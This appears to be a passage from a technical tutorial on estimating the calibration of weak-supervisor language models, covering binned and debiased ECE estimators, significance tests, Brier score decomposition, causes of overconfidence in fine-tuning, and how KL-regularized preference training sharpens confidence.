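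Applying the ECE formula from the first section to these bins gives the *binned estimate* of ECE. This is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of labels in each bin.

The average of $c_i - y_i$ over the whole sample is simpler than ECE and worth computing first. This signed gap needs no bins and is unbiased. For the overconfident supervisor, its expected value is 0.093, and with 200 labels the 95% interval is about 0.03 to 0.15. It doesn't replace ECE, because overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others.

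### Errors in the binned estimate

Suppose a supervisor is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy $p$ in some bin. Among $m$ checked labels from that bin, the observed accuracy will differ from $p$ by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The absolute value turns every chance difference into a positive gap, so the differences can't cancel between bins. For roughly normal errors, the average absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

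$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

A perfectly calibrated supervisor is likely to have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on 200 checked labels if the labels are split equally among ten bins and accuracy is near 0.8 in each. Each bin then holds 20 labels, and the expected gap between its measured accuracy and its average confidence is √(2/π) × 0.4 / √20, or about 0.07. The measured ECE falls to about 0.02 with 2,000 labels and to 0.01 with about 10,000.

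The bias is smaller when a supervisor is miscalibrated, because noise then moves the gaps in both directions. With 200 labels, the overconfident supervisor's expected estimate is about 0.11, against a true ECE of 0.093. If its stated confidence were correct, the estimate would still average about 0.04, even though its true ECE would be zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) also found that the bias grew as the true error shrank, in simulations based on real image classifiers. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy when a developer wants to show that a supervisor has little calibration error left.

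Using fewer bins puts more labels in each and reduces this noise, but it also hides real errors. Suppose half the labels in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin has a gap of zero even though the confidence in each half is off by five points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They tested an image classifier that they had already recalibrated, using 25,000 images, far more than a typical checked sample. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

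The positions of the bin edges also matter. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. A predictor that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it gives them 0.501 and 0.499 instead, its true ECE jumps to 0.499, even though each score has moved by only 0.001 and the scores now rank the two cases perfectly. With equal-width bins, the estimate is about 0.5 if the number of bins is even, because an edge separates the two scores, and 0 if it is odd, because both scores fall in the middle bin.

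No estimator avoids all of these problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that any estimate of the squared version of ECE can be badly wrong for some data, however large the sample. Any usable estimate has to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. That's usually reasonable for softmax scores. It's less safe for verbalized confidence, because a model may use 90% and 95% for quite different kinds of question. But verbalized scores take so few values that each can often have its own bin.

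### Estimators with less bias

The easiest improvement is to use *equal-mass* bins, which each contain the same number of labels, instead of equal-width bins. A two-class supervisor's confidence never falls below 0.5, so five of ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1 are always empty, and an overconfident supervisor may put most of its labels in the top bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had lower bias for all three binned estimators they compared. However, an equal-mass bin covering rare low scores may be wide and mix labels with very different confidence. Equal-width bins remain common. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, uses ten of them by default.

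A developer can also subtract the expected noise. Kumar and colleagues studied a *debiased estimator* from weather forecasting, which works with squared gaps. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ checked labels, with average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and a share $\bar{y}_b$ of right labels, the estimate over $B$ bins is

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

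Suppose a bin has 20 labels with average confidence 0.80. If 17 are right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0067, so the bin contributes −0.0042. The contribution is negative because the gap is smaller than chance would normally produce. If only 12 are right, the squared gap is 0.040 and the correction is 0.013, so the bin contributes 0.027. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the number of labels needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas their bound without it grows linearly with the number of bins.

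This estimator can give a negative total, which a developer should report as it stands or as zero, with a note. It also can't recover errors that cancel inside a bin. Its square root isn't comparable with ordinary ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For the overconfident supervisor, the true square root is 0.107 and the true ordinary ECE is 0.093. For ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new bin accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much the added noise raises ECE on average, and subtracting that amount. They offer this as a heuristic, without a proof.

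Roelofs and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the number of equal-mass bins. Starting from two bins, the developer adds one at a time until some bin has lower accuracy than the bin below it, then uses the last number before that happened. On simulated data resembling real classifiers, the average absolute bias was about a third lower than with the debiased estimator, though the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. The rule assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. A supervisor with a cluster of confident mistakes at the top of its range would violate that assumption, and the rule might then stop at too few bins to show the cluster.

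Two estimators from 2026 don't use fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber's *rankECE* sorts the labels by confidence, multiplies the errors $y_i - c_i$ of each pair of neighbours, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so they share any systematic error, while their independent noise averages out. At confidence 0.94, two right labels give a product of 0.0036, one right and one wrong give −0.056, and two wrong ones give 0.88. If accuracy is 0.94, these products average zero. If it is 0.80, they average 0.0196, which is the square of the 0.14 gap between confidence and accuracy. The estimate is never too high on average. On samples of 100 to 10,000 product reviews, it was closer than binned estimates to a reference value for all four sentiment classifiers tested. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With 200 labels, it allows the estimate to differ from its own average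 by about 0.22, while the overconfident supervisor's true squared error is only 0.011.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses most of the checked sample to learn where the supervisor is overconfident or underconfident, and the rest to measure by how much. Suppose the first part indicates overconfidence at 0.94. Each held-out label with that confidence then contributes $0.94 - y_i$, which is 0.94 if the label is wrong and −0.06 if it is right. If the actual accuracy is 0.80, these contributions average 0.14, the true gap. If the first part had picked the wrong direction, the average would be −0.14. Mistakes in the learned part can therefore only lower the estimate on average. Rotating the held-out part allows every checked label to be used in the measurement. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

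Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, replacing the real answers with simulated ones so that they knew the true calibration error. For ordinary ECE, most methods that fit and measured on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Still, the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE on 15 equal-mass bins. The classifiers worked on tabular data, the smallest test set had 915 examples, and most true errors were small (the median was 0.012). The comparison is therefore weak evidence about 200 labels from an overconfident language model. For a sample that size, equal-mass bins with a correction for noise are a sensible default.

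### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

The jump from 0 to 0.499 in the two-case example comes from the definition of ECE, so a better estimator can't remove it. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the *distance from calibration* instead, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving both scores back to 0.5 changes them by only 0.001 on average. The distance can't be calculated exactly from confidence and correctness alone, but some measures have a known relationship to it.

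*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces bins with a weighted average over labels with similar confidence, using the data to set how similar they must be, and then computes the calibration error of the smoothed values. There are no bin edges to choose, and tiny changes in the confidence scores no longer make the result jump. But a developer can't compare the result directly with a published ECE, because it measures a different quantity. For developers who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten equal bins, this adds 0.1, which is more than the overconfident supervisor's ECE.

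### Tests and intervals

Since even a calibrated supervisor has a positive estimated ECE, the useful comparison is with what chance alone would produce. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a test that works with any calibration measure:

1. Keep the checked sample's confidence scores.
2. Draw a new right-or-wrong outcome for each label, using its stated confidence as the probability of "right".
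3. Compute the ECE of these simulated outcomes, with the same bins.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and count how often the simulated ECE exceeds the real one.

If fewer than 5% of the simulated values are higher than the measured ECE, the developer rejects perfect calibration. It also helps to report the average simulated value, which shows how much of the measured ECE could be due to noise. This average depends on the scores as well as the sample size, so it can differ between two supervisors. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns that comparing their raw ECE estimates isn't necessarily meaningful, because the test may reject perfect calibration for the supervisor with the lower ECE and not for the other.

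When the sample is small, failing to reject is only weak evidence of calibration. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took over 10,000 labels, and with fewer than 500 only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A test aimed at one kind of error needs less data than a general test, which has to allow for every possible pattern of miscalibration. By a rough calculation, a test of the signed gap would detect the supervisor's overconfidence about nine times in ten with 200 labels. Chatterjee and Barber's general test would detect it only about a third of the time, if the scores were spread narrowly around the five values.

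The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is the *bootstrap*. The developer draws $n$ labels from the checked sample with replacement, recalculates the estimate, repeats this 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap measures variability but doesn't remove bias. Each resample adds noise to the noise already in the sample, so for ordinary binned ECE the whole interval tends to be too high and almost never includes zero. Bootstrapping a debiased or smooth estimate is safer. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) bootstraps smooth ECE and chooses the amount of smoothing again in every resample, so that the interval reflects that choice too. If several examples come from one multiple-choice question, as in the datasets Burns and colleagues used, the developer should resample whole questions, because errors on examples from the same question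 are related.

### Brier score and log loss

*Proper scoring rules* need no bins. They give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true probability. The two standard ones here are the *Brier score*, the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, and *log loss*, the average of $-\log c_i$ for right labels and $-\log(1-c_i)$ for wrong ones. Lower is better for both. A sample average gives an unbiased estimate of either, and its standard error gives a simple confidence interval.

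As the first section mentioned, the Brier score mixes calibration with ranking. A standard identity separates the two. For scores that take a few values $c_b$, let $w_b$ be the share of labels at each, $q_b$ the accuracy there, and $\bar{q}$ the overall accuracy. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives, the expected squared error at one value is

$$q_b(1-c_b)^2 + (1-q_b)c_b^2 = (c_b-q_b)^2 + q_b(1-q_b)$$

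Averaging over the values and rearranging the second term gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(c_b-q_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(q_b-\bar{q})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. *Resolution* is the variance of accuracy across the confidence values. It is zero when accuracy is the same at all of them, in which case filtering can't help. The last term depends only on the supervisor's overall accuracy. Here are the three terms for the overconfident supervisor, the same supervisor after perfect recalibration, and one that assigns 0.70 to every label:

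| Supervisor (70% accurate) | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.626 |
| Recalibrated | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.561 |
| Always 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.611 |

The overconfident supervisor has a better Brier score than the constant one because its resolution outweighs its calibration error, but it has a worse log loss because log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong label at 0.988 confidence adds a penalty of 4.42 under log loss, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. Log loss becomes infinite if a wrong label has a confidence of exactly 1, which can easily happen with verbalized confidence. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into the same three kinds of term,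 so log loss can be split this way too.

When the scores take many values, the split needs bins again, and noise inflates resolution just as it inflates calibration error. If accuracy were 0.8 at every level of confidence, the true resolution would be zero, but the estimate from 200 labels in ten bins would still be about 0.007, over a third of the overconfident supervisor's true resolution.

### Calibration by class and by subgroup

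Everything so far concerns *top-label calibration*, which compares the confidence in the chosen label with how often that label is right. It can hide differences between classes. Suppose a supervisor's "yes" and "no" labels at confidence 0.80 are equally common, but "yes" is right 70% of the time and "no" 90%. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the top-label gap is zero. A developer who filters at 0.80 and expects both labels to be equally reliable will get three times as many errors among the "yes" labels.

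*Classwise calibration*, which Kumar and colleagues call marginal calibration, requires the probability of each class to match how often that class is correct. It matters most for soft labels with more than two classes, because the student then also learns from the probabilities of the classes the supervisor didn't choose. Filtering hard labels uses only the highest probability.

*Subgroup calibration* applies the same check separately to each kind of example, such as questions from one dataset or texts above a certain length. A supervisor that is overconfident on ethics questions and underconfident on sentiment can look calibrated overall, and filtering by confidence would then keep too many wrong ethics labels. But splitting 200 checked labels evenly among four subgroups leaves 50 in each, which widens the 95% margin on the signed gap from about 0.06 to 0.12 for a supervisor like the one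 in the table. A developer who suspects poor calibration in one subgroup should check extra labels from it, then weight the subgroups by their true sizes when calculating overall figures.

### What a report should state

An ECE of 0.11 means little unless the reader knows how many labels the developer checked, how the developer chose them, and which confidence score, prompt, ECE estimator and bins the developer used. The report should also give accuracy, average confidence, the ECE that chance alone would produce, and a measure of ranking such as AUROC or a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate of the kept labels against the fraction kept.

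For the overconfident supervisor, a typical report might read: "We checked 200 labels drawn at random from the 10,000 we will use for training. Accuracy was 0.70 and average confidence was 0.79, a difference of 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). ECE with one bin per confidence value was 0.11; perfectly calibrated scores would have given about 0.04. AUROC was 0.69 (0.61 to 0.77)."

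## Why fine-tuned classifiers become overconfident

The overconfident supervisor in the earlier examples is a perfectly calibrated supervisor with its logits doubled. Doubling the logits raises confidence scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.692, 0.845, 0.941 and 0.988 without changing any label. Fine-tuning often has a similar effect, because larger logits keep lowering the training loss even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

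### How the training loss enlarges logits

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p$ for an example whose correct answer has probability $p$. With two classes, it depends only on $m$, the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's logit:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

The model is right whenever $m$ is positive, but the loss is never zero. At $m = 1.39$ the correct answer has probability 0.80 and the loss is 0.223. Doubling $m$ raises the probability to 0.941 and cuts the loss to 0.061. A model that gets every training example right can therefore always lower its loss by scaling up its logits.

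On new examples, where the model makes mistakes, the same multiplication can raise the loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that every example starts with confidence 0.80, and that the model is right on all of its training examples but on only 80% of new ones:

| Logits | Confidence | Loss on training examples | Average loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| Doubled | 0.941 | 0.061 | 0.615 |
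| Quadrupled | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.113 |

Training minimizes only the loss on training examples, so it keeps moving down the table.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this process for linear classifiers. Two classes are *linearly separable* if some weight vector $w$ makes $w \cdot x$ positive for every training example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Multiplying such a $w$ by a number greater than 1 brings the loss closer to zero, so no finite set of weights minimizes it. This scaling makes the classifier more confident without changing its labels, which depend only on the direction of $w$. Soudry and colleagues proved that the length of $w$ keeps growing while its direction slowly converges to the one with the largest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples.

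The growth slows because each example changes the weights in proportion to $1 - p$. In the simplest case, once $p$ is close to one, the odds on the correct answer grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Ten times as many steps would turn odds of 99 to 1 into about 990 to 1. The proof is for linear classifiers and covers deep networks only in a restricted setting. However, the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier is linear, and a large model can usually separate a few hundred training examples.

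Developers have a reason to keep training even while the validation loss is rising. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that larger margins give better guarantees of accuracy on new data, and Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can still help at that stage. A developer who watches only accuracy may therefore train well past the point where confidence was most reliable.

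### Calibration on training examples and on new ones

A model can look almost perfectly calibrated on its own training data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the ECE on new data into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{new}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{new}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

In their experiments, the first part was close to zero across architectures, model sizes and training lengths. The second part was no larger than the difference between the error rates on new data and on training data. They report that both patterns hold in many natural settings, with known exceptions.

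In one experiment, a vision transformer learned to tell cars from trucks by training on 10,000 images for 100 *epochs* (passes through the data). Early on, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and new images, even though the model misclassified more than 20% of the new images. Later, the ECE went to zero on the training images but rose close to the error rate on new ones. Continued logit growth leads to this result because once confidence is nearly 1 on every label, the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly the share of labels that are wrong.

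Carrell and colleagues also varied the training set size from 500 to 10,000 images. Models trained on smaller sets had higher error on new images, and their ECE rose roughly in line with that error. A model that received new images in every epoch kept its ECE at or below about 0.05, even while its error was high. Overconfidence is therefore more likely to come from training repeatedly on a limited set of examples than from training for many steps. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes an extreme case in which training with the Muon optimizer reduced ECE to near zero on the training data, but ECE on the test data remained high.

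### From Guo and colleagues to pretrained transformers

Overconfidence became a prominent concern after Guo and colleagues compared old and new image classifiers in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer residual network had an ECE of 0.165. Among text classifiers, ECE ranged from 0.009 for a model that sorted Reuters news articles into eight categories to 0.080 for one that sorted other articles into 20.

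Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of the image networks at a time. ECE rose with more layers, with more filters per layer, and with batch normalization, which standardizes a network's internal values during training. It fell with more *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The researchers said they could not claim causality. Their clearest evidence for the mechanism came from tracking a 110-layer network during training. Its log loss on test images rose for a long stretch, while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%.

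The trend towards worse calibration didn't continue in every newer architecture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found consistent differences between families of image models, and Carrell and colleagues cite it as showing that transformers and other non-convolutional networks were better calibrated than earlier convolutional ones.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models with 110 million parameters each, on three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases, and choosing the most likely continuation of a scene. ECE was 0.018 to 0.027 on new examples from the same datasets, and 0.036 to 0.126 on related datasets from other sources. Calibration was worst on a deliberately difficult set of continuations, where the models were right 34% to 42%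 of the time. A supervisor that is well calibrated on data like its training set can therefore still be overconfident on the data it has to label.

### Fine-tuned language models since 2025

Recent results on larger language models look much more like the 2017 findings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on five question-answering tasks:

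| Task | Training examples | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 0.220 | 0.205 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 0.152 | 0.112 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

On most of these tasks the ECE is close to the error rate, as it was at the end of training in Carrell and colleagues' experiment. The model there assigned a confidence near 1 to almost all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

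The tasks differ in difficulty, so only the two Winogrande rows isolate the effect of training-set size. Both use the same kind of question, which asks the model to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. With about four times as many examples, ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.148. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.993, so the extra examples improved calibration by making the model more accurate, without making it less confident.

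This matters for weak supervisors, which developers often train on a few hundred or a few thousand trusted labels. Desai and Durrett's models had far more training data (one of their datasets has over half a million sentence pairs), which may help explain their better calibration. Burns and colleagues also reported good calibration for their supervisors, but this may not hold for a supervisor trained on much less data.

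#### Training on what the model already knows

Wang and colleagues found another cause, specific to pretrained models: fine-tuning on questions the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each training question several times and used its answers to sort the questions into "known" and "unknown". They then built six equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known. ECE rose with the share of known questions, and even one known question in five raised it. The pattern also appeared with other datasets and three other models.

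Fine-tuning on known questions may cause overconfidence because the model already answers them correctly, so further training lowers the loss mostly by enlarging the logits. When Wang and colleagues trained only on known questions, accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. When they trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

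Confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers less well after training on known questions. In tests on data from outside the training set, it averaged above 85% for both, and the reported AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. Doubling every logit in a two-class supervisor would not lower AUROC, because it keeps the labels in the same order of confidence. Fine-tuning changes some examples' logits more than others, so a developer can't assume that it only rescales them.

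Removing the known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration got better on ARC-Challenge but worse on OpenBookQA.

#### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune language models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices added to them. Models can still become overconfident when so few parameters are trained; the ECEs in the table above come from LoRA. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect of known questions when they trained all the weights. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using RoBERTa on a standard collection of language tasks. The LoRA models were calibrated about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones, and better on some tasks. Freezing one matrix in each pair reduced ECE further but lowered accuracy somewhat.

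A different approach is to learn a distribution over the added weights instead of a single value for each. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced ECE by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and that training took about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA. But a lower ECE doesn't establish that the scores are more useful for finding wrong labels.

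### Training choices that reduce overconfidence

Several common training methods limit logit growth. *Label smoothing* moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the correct answer to an even spread over all $K$ answers. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct answer's target is 0.95, so the loss is lowest at a logit difference of 2.94 and rises beyond it. *Focal loss* multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.01, which slows logit growth but doesn't stop it. *Mixup* trains the model on weighted averages of two examples and their labels.

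Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested whether these methods help confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained three image networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. The averages over the three networks are:

| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.921 | 0.865 |
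| Focal loss | 0.919 | 0.861 |
| Mixup | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Label smoothing | 0.826 | 0.849 |

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that all three methods improved calibration, but none gave a higher average AUROC than ordinary training. Focal loss had the best trade-off, cutting one network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057 while lowering average AUROC by less than half a point on either dataset. An earlier version of this work, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), attributes the drops in AUROC to such methods lowering confidence on all examples, including those the model gets right. However, Zhu and colleagues improved both calibration and ranking by steering training towards *flat minima*, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

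#### Label smoothing and error detection

Label smoothing has the largest cost in the table, even though the smoothed targets keep the same order. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the problem to its effect on the largest logit. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing changes the gradient on that logit by

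$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the model's answer is wrong. A positive value pushes the logit down. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value is +0.05 for an answer that is certainly right and −0.05 for one that is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the model deserves to be confident, and props it up where the model is wrong.

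Xia and colleagues tested an image classifier on a mixture of photographs and sketches, keeping the most confident 10% of its predictions. Without label smoothing, 1.2% of the photographs they kept had wrong labels. With the smoothing strength $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this rose to 2.3%, 3.3% and 3.8%. For sketches, which the classifier had not trained on, the error rate rose from 6.4% without smoothing to 27.4% with $\alpha$ at 0.3. Smoothing also made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones on two yes-or-no tasks with tabular data and on film reviews. On the reviews, the smoothed model made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers, so a developer who chose a supervisor by accuracy alone would have picked the worse one for filtering.

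Dividing each example's logits by their overall size largely repaired how the smoothed image models ranked their predictions, but this fix doesn't carry over directly to a two-class supervisor. Xia and colleagues subtract the average logit before dividing, which leaves two logits of equal size and opposite sign when there are only two classes. Dividing them by their overall size then gives every label the same score.

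Smoothing doesn't reliably improve calibration in language models either. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, it raised ECE on new examples from the same datasets to between 0.061 and 0.100, but it usually helped on data from other sources. On the difficult continuations, it reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.119 to 0.021. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) also found that smoothing raised ECE on all of its tasks. Wang and colleagues got better results by smoothing only the examples the model already fitted well. On the small Winogrande set, this lowered ECE from 0.205 to 0.089 and raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.1%. They measured only accuracy and ECE, so the method's effect on ranking is unknown.

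#### Early stopping and weight decay

Stopping training earlier limits how far the logits can grow. Zhu and colleagues found that ranking can also deteriorate late in training, so an earlier version of the model may be better at ranking as well as better calibrated. But stopping earlier sometimes means lower accuracy. The error rate of Guo and colleagues' network fell by two points while its log loss was getting worse, and stopping when the log loss began to worsen would have missed that improvement. More weight decay also limits the logits, since it penalizes the large weights that produce large logits, but Guo and colleagues measured its effect only on calibration and accuracy, not on ranking.

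Most of the evidence on ranking comes from image classifiers trained from scratch, so it may not apply to fine-tuned language models. A reasonable default is to train with ordinary cross-entropy, save several versions of the model, and compare them on held-out examples by the fraction of correct labels among those each would keep at the intended coverage. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* likewise recommends training without label smoothing and correcting the confidence afterwards by temperature scaling. That order makes sense for filtering because a later correction can fix inflated confidence but can't easily restore a lost ranking.

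### Keeping scored examples out of training

A supervisor should never score the examples it was fine-tuned on. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a supervisor on 500 trusted labels until it gets all of them right with confidence near 0.99. On those examples, the ECE is about 0.01, and the AUROC can't be calculated because there are no wrong labels. Any confidence cut-off would appear to give 100% purity. On new examples, the same supervisor might be right only 78% of the time with almost the same confidence. If some of the trusted labels were wrong, it may have memorised those mistakes and would repeat them with high confidence.

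The simplest safeguard is to split the trusted labels, for example by training on 400 and keeping 100 as the checked sample. The developer shouldn't also use those 100 to decide when to stop training, because the version that happens to do best on them will look better than it is. The developer should also keep examples from the same question together, as Burns and colleagues did, and remove near-copies of the training examples from the data that the supervisor will label.

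With so few trusted labels, setting aside 100 is expensive and still gives a small checked sample. *Cross-fitting* uses all 500 for both purposes:

1. Divide the 500 examples into five groups of 100.
2. Fine-tune five supervisors, each on a different set of four groups.
3. Have each supervisor label and score the group that it didn't train on.
4. Combine the results into a checked sample of 500.

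This takes five fine-tuning runs, and the checked sample describes those five supervisors. A sixth supervisor trained on all 500 labels, or an average of the five supervisors' probabilities, could be more or less confident. The developer can avoid this mismatch by having each of the five supervisors label a random fifth of the unlabelled data, so that the weak labels and the checked sample come from the same mixture of models.

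## What preference training does to confidence

Many small models that could serve as weak supervisors are chat models, which developers pretrain, then train to follow instructions, and then train to produce responses that people prefer. Pretraining and supervised instruction tuning minimize cross-entropy, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. Preference training instead rewards responses that people like, and the probabilities that earn the most reward are generally not calibrated.

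### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses $y$ with a high reward $r(y)$. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, a model trained only to maximize reward would end up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

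$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best $\pi$ by first combining the two terms:

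$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator doesn't add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only at

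$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies if the reward comes from an automatic correctness check instead of human preferences.

For two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and the reward multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

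Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to about 11, so the probability of A rises to 0.92. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 0.988, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to over 0.9999. Real training may stop well before this optimum, and it rewards whole responses, not answer letters, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

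### When sharpening harms calibration

The rise from 0.60 to 0.92 is a mistake only if fewer than 92% of such labels are right. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On that view, the new probability is calibrated if the factor $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$ matches the strength of the evidence. Suppose the base model is calibrated, and the reward favours the right answer 88% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the base model's. The odds that the reward is right are then about 7.4 to 1, and 0.92 is the correct probability. If the reward favours the right answer only 70% of the time, 78% of the labels at 0.92 will be right. If the reward depends only on style, 60% will be right. Developers usually choose $\beta$ to balance reward against closeness to the original model, so there is no reason to expect the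 factor to match the strength of the evidence.

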